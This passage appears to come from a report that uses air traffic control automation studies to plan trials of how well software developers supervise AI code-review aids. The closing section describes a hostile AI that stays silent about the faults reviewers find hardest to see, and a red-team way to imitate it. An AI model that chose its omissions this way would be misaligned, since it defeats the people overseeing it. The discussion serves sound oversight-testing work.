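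*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students. Each student first took a separate hour-long test of judging pairs of aircraft, then watched 25 minutes of training, practised without automation for half an hour and spent five minutes learning about the automation. For one group, software then highlighted aircraft that might conflict; for the other, it resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students were supposed to handle themselves.

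Students whose software resolved conflicts itself took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, but they didn't catch significantly fewer of them. This trial is closer to an oversight test than MUFASA was, because the software actually made mistakes. However, six failures in 90 minutes is far more than a controller would tolerate in a working system, so the students had good reason to stay alert.

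About 85% of the variation in the study's response times was within students, and 15% was between them. The formula that Buser and colleagues used for baggage screeners gives a reliability of about 0.52 for six response times, too low to tell which students were generally fast. Some of the variation within students came from differences between the six conflicts, not from inconsistency. Students were also less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was higher than their own average.

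Griffiths and colleagues repeated part of a 2022 study of 102 students from the same university. In that study, students responded more slowly after their trust in the software rose, especially if they already trusted it more than others did. The new study tested another 102 students under the same kind of automation and found no such effect. The separate hour-long test, which only the new study included, may have made some difference, although average performance was about the same in both studies. A subtle finding can therefore fail to replicate even with a large sample of similar people doing almost the same task.

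The table shows the smallest effect that a trial of each size would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual significance threshold. For the controllers, who each worked under every condition, the effect is in standard deviations of the change within a person. For the students, it is in standard deviations between people.

| Trial | Participants | Smallest effect it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
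| Each NASA study | 8 retired or former controllers | 1.2 |
| MUFASA and the FAA study | 16 controllers each | 0.75 |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students in two groups | 0.4 |

A trial with eight experts can detect only a very large effect, and it is expensive to staff. Besides its eight participants, Mercer and colleagues' trial needed four more retired controllers to run the surrounding airspace and 12 people to play pilots. Students are much cheaper, but a precise result about beginners may be wrong for professionals. The software company could use students or contractors to discard ideas that make no difference to anyone, then test the few that remain on its own developers. It shouldn't use students or contractors to set the detection rate it promises to a customer.

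### False alarms in real traffic

Simulations can't show what years of false alarms do to a controller. Safety software at control centres sounds an alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close, and many of these alerts are wrong. If controllers learned to ignore the alerts, the safeguard would fail when it was needed.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined records of 495 real alerts in the United States. Overall, 45% were false, and the share varied from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

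That is reassuring, and it comes from real work. But the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports that the data came from only five centres, which is a small number for comparing centres. The controllers were also looking for conflicts themselves, so they didn't depend on the alert. A developer who opens only the changes that an automatic checker flags does depend on the checker, so false alarms could affect her more.

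False alarms can also be far more common than they were in the American data. At one West African control centre, experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller who ignored every one of those alerts would have been right more than 99% of the time.

An evaluator would learn very little from counting ignored alerts alone. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA report, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief. To tell neglect from good judgement, Wickens and colleagues had to work out whether each alert was true and whether the controller had already acted. The software company would need the same information about every warning its developers dismiss.

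### From a simulator to live traffic

Researchers now want AI to do some of the controlling. Project Bluebird brings together NATS, which provides air traffic control in Britain, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They plan to make the tests more realistic before giving an AI any authority over aircraft.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-only simulation, faster than real time | Failures across a huge amount of traffic | How people respond to the AI |
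| Real-time simulation with controllers | Whether experts find its work acceptable | How everyone behaves when lives are at stake |
| Shadow trial on live traffic, with no authority | Whether it copes with real conditions | What would have happened if pilots had followed it |
| Limited use in real operations | How the whole system works | Failures too rare to appear during the trial |

For the first two stages, the project built a detailed simulation of British airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how the simulation runs faster than real time, includes uncertainty about how aircraft will fly, and can use recorded or live traffic. Human instructors can also watch an AI at work and assess it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the researchers adapted the assessment NATS uses on its basic course for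 trainee controllers. The instructors already know how to apply this standard, although they could still judge the same performance differently.

The AI agents failed their first trial, according to an article published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. The project team blamed a lack of processing power and considered the agents' method sound. If that's right, it's a good argument for working in stages, because a computer-only simulation can wait for a slow agent to decide, but aircraft in a real-time simulation keep moving. The article also says that a pass or fail "wasn't the aim", which is reasonable for a first attempt. But later stages only protect people if the team decides in advance what result would stop the project.

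The project planned shadow trials as its next step, in 2026. Aerospace America describes an experiment in which an AI would receive live information about aircraft but have no power to direct them. IBTimes UK reports that operational trials lasting several years would probably follow before any control centre adopted such a system.

In a shadow trial, the AI's decisions are not carried out, so the longer the trial runs, the more the real traffic can differ from the traffic those decisions would have produced. Suppose that at ten o'clock the AI would turn an aircraft left, but the human controller leaves it on course. By five past ten, the AI is making decisions about a situation it might never have created. The researchers could copy the ten o'clock traffic into a simulation and carry out the AI's decisions there.

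Bluebird mainly examines whether an AI can do the job and leaves open how well people would supervise it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, came closer to testing supervision. In this study, called MAHALO, an AI handled the routine work and proposed solutions to conflicts, and controllers in Italy and Sweden accepted, changed or, in Sweden only, rejected them. Of the 34 controllers who took part, 32 provided usable data. They responded better when the AI aimed for a gap between aircraft close to the one they preferred.

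The MAHALO team planned to train a separate model on each controller's own solutions, but 36 solved conflicts per person weren't enough. Instead, the team built the personal models by looking for patterns in the solutions. An afternoon of a reviewer's work may likewise be too little to build a digital twin of that reviewer.

### Disguised repeats for code reviewers

The disguised repeat is the most useful method to borrow. The software company could take a faulty change, rename the variables, reorder the functions and move it to another part of the program. Each developer would review both versions, some weeks apart and among ordinary changes. Rewriting code may make a fault easier to see, whereas rotating a radar picture keeps every distance and angle the same, so half of the developers should review the original first and the other half the rewritten version.

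The results would separate the two parts of the residual variance, which was 0.1475 in the earlier example with 10 reviewers and 40 cases. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to inconsistency is half the share of verdicts that change on a repeat. If developers changed 20% of their verdicts, inconsistency would account for 0.10 of the 0.1475. The other 0.0475 would reflect lasting differences in which faults each developer tends to miss.

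A second look by the same developer may catch a fault that she missed through inconsistency, but a fault she always misses needs a different reviewer. With 20 developers and 10 disguised pairs each, the company could estimate the 20% figure to within about 6 percentage points.

It could also run an improved version of MUFASA by showing a developer her own earlier verdicts as advice from an AI. For a random half of them, the label would name a colleague as the source instead. The replays should include changes that she wrongly approved the first time. If she rejects the advice to approve one of these, she has caught an error, whereas the Irish controllers could only turn down safe solutions.

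Letting people practise before measuring their performance is also worth copying, depending on what the company wants to measure. Griffiths and colleagues gave students an hour of training and practice before measuring how well they supervised the software, so confusion about the controls was less likely to affect the results. The FAA's controllers were still getting used to their new tool when the measurements began. A company that wants to know how developers will perform after six months should let them practise until their scores stop rising, but one that is worried about the first week should test them during that week.

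Air traffic controllers also need a licence, have to keep showing that they are competent, and must take regular breaks. A trial of licensed, rested controllers is therefore a fair guide to work done under the same rules. The company could let developers review changes to the payment system only after they have done well on enough seeded faults, and could test them again after a long absence. But if it runs a trial with rested, qualified reviewers and then lets unqualified or tired reviewers approve changes, it shouldn't quote the trial's result.

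### How far the comparison goes

Control centres choose controllers carefully and train them to follow common procedures, partly so that one can take over from another. Software companies usually hire developers for their ability to write code, and their ability to review it may vary more. A sample of 16 people that is barely adequate for controllers will often be too small for developers.

Air traffic control also has an unusually clear measure of failure, because a simulator can detect at any moment whether two aircraft are too close. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a program that might contain a hidden back door. However, this measure shows only whether a solution is safe. Controllers have no agreed standard for which of several safe solutions is best, and that is what the people in MUFASA disagreed about.

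The comparison is weakest when the AI might be working against its reviewers. Pilots don't try to hide their aircraft from controllers, and false alerts come from errors in predicting where the aircraft will go. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose which six conflicts the software would miss, whereas a hostile system would make that choice itself. Wickens and colleagues' records suggest which conflicts it might choose. Controllers relied more on the alert when a conflict was difficult to visualize, so a system that stayed silent about those conflicts would do much more harm than one that failed at random. A trial could imitate this by having a red team study which faults reviewers miss without help, then programming the AI aid to overlook those faults.
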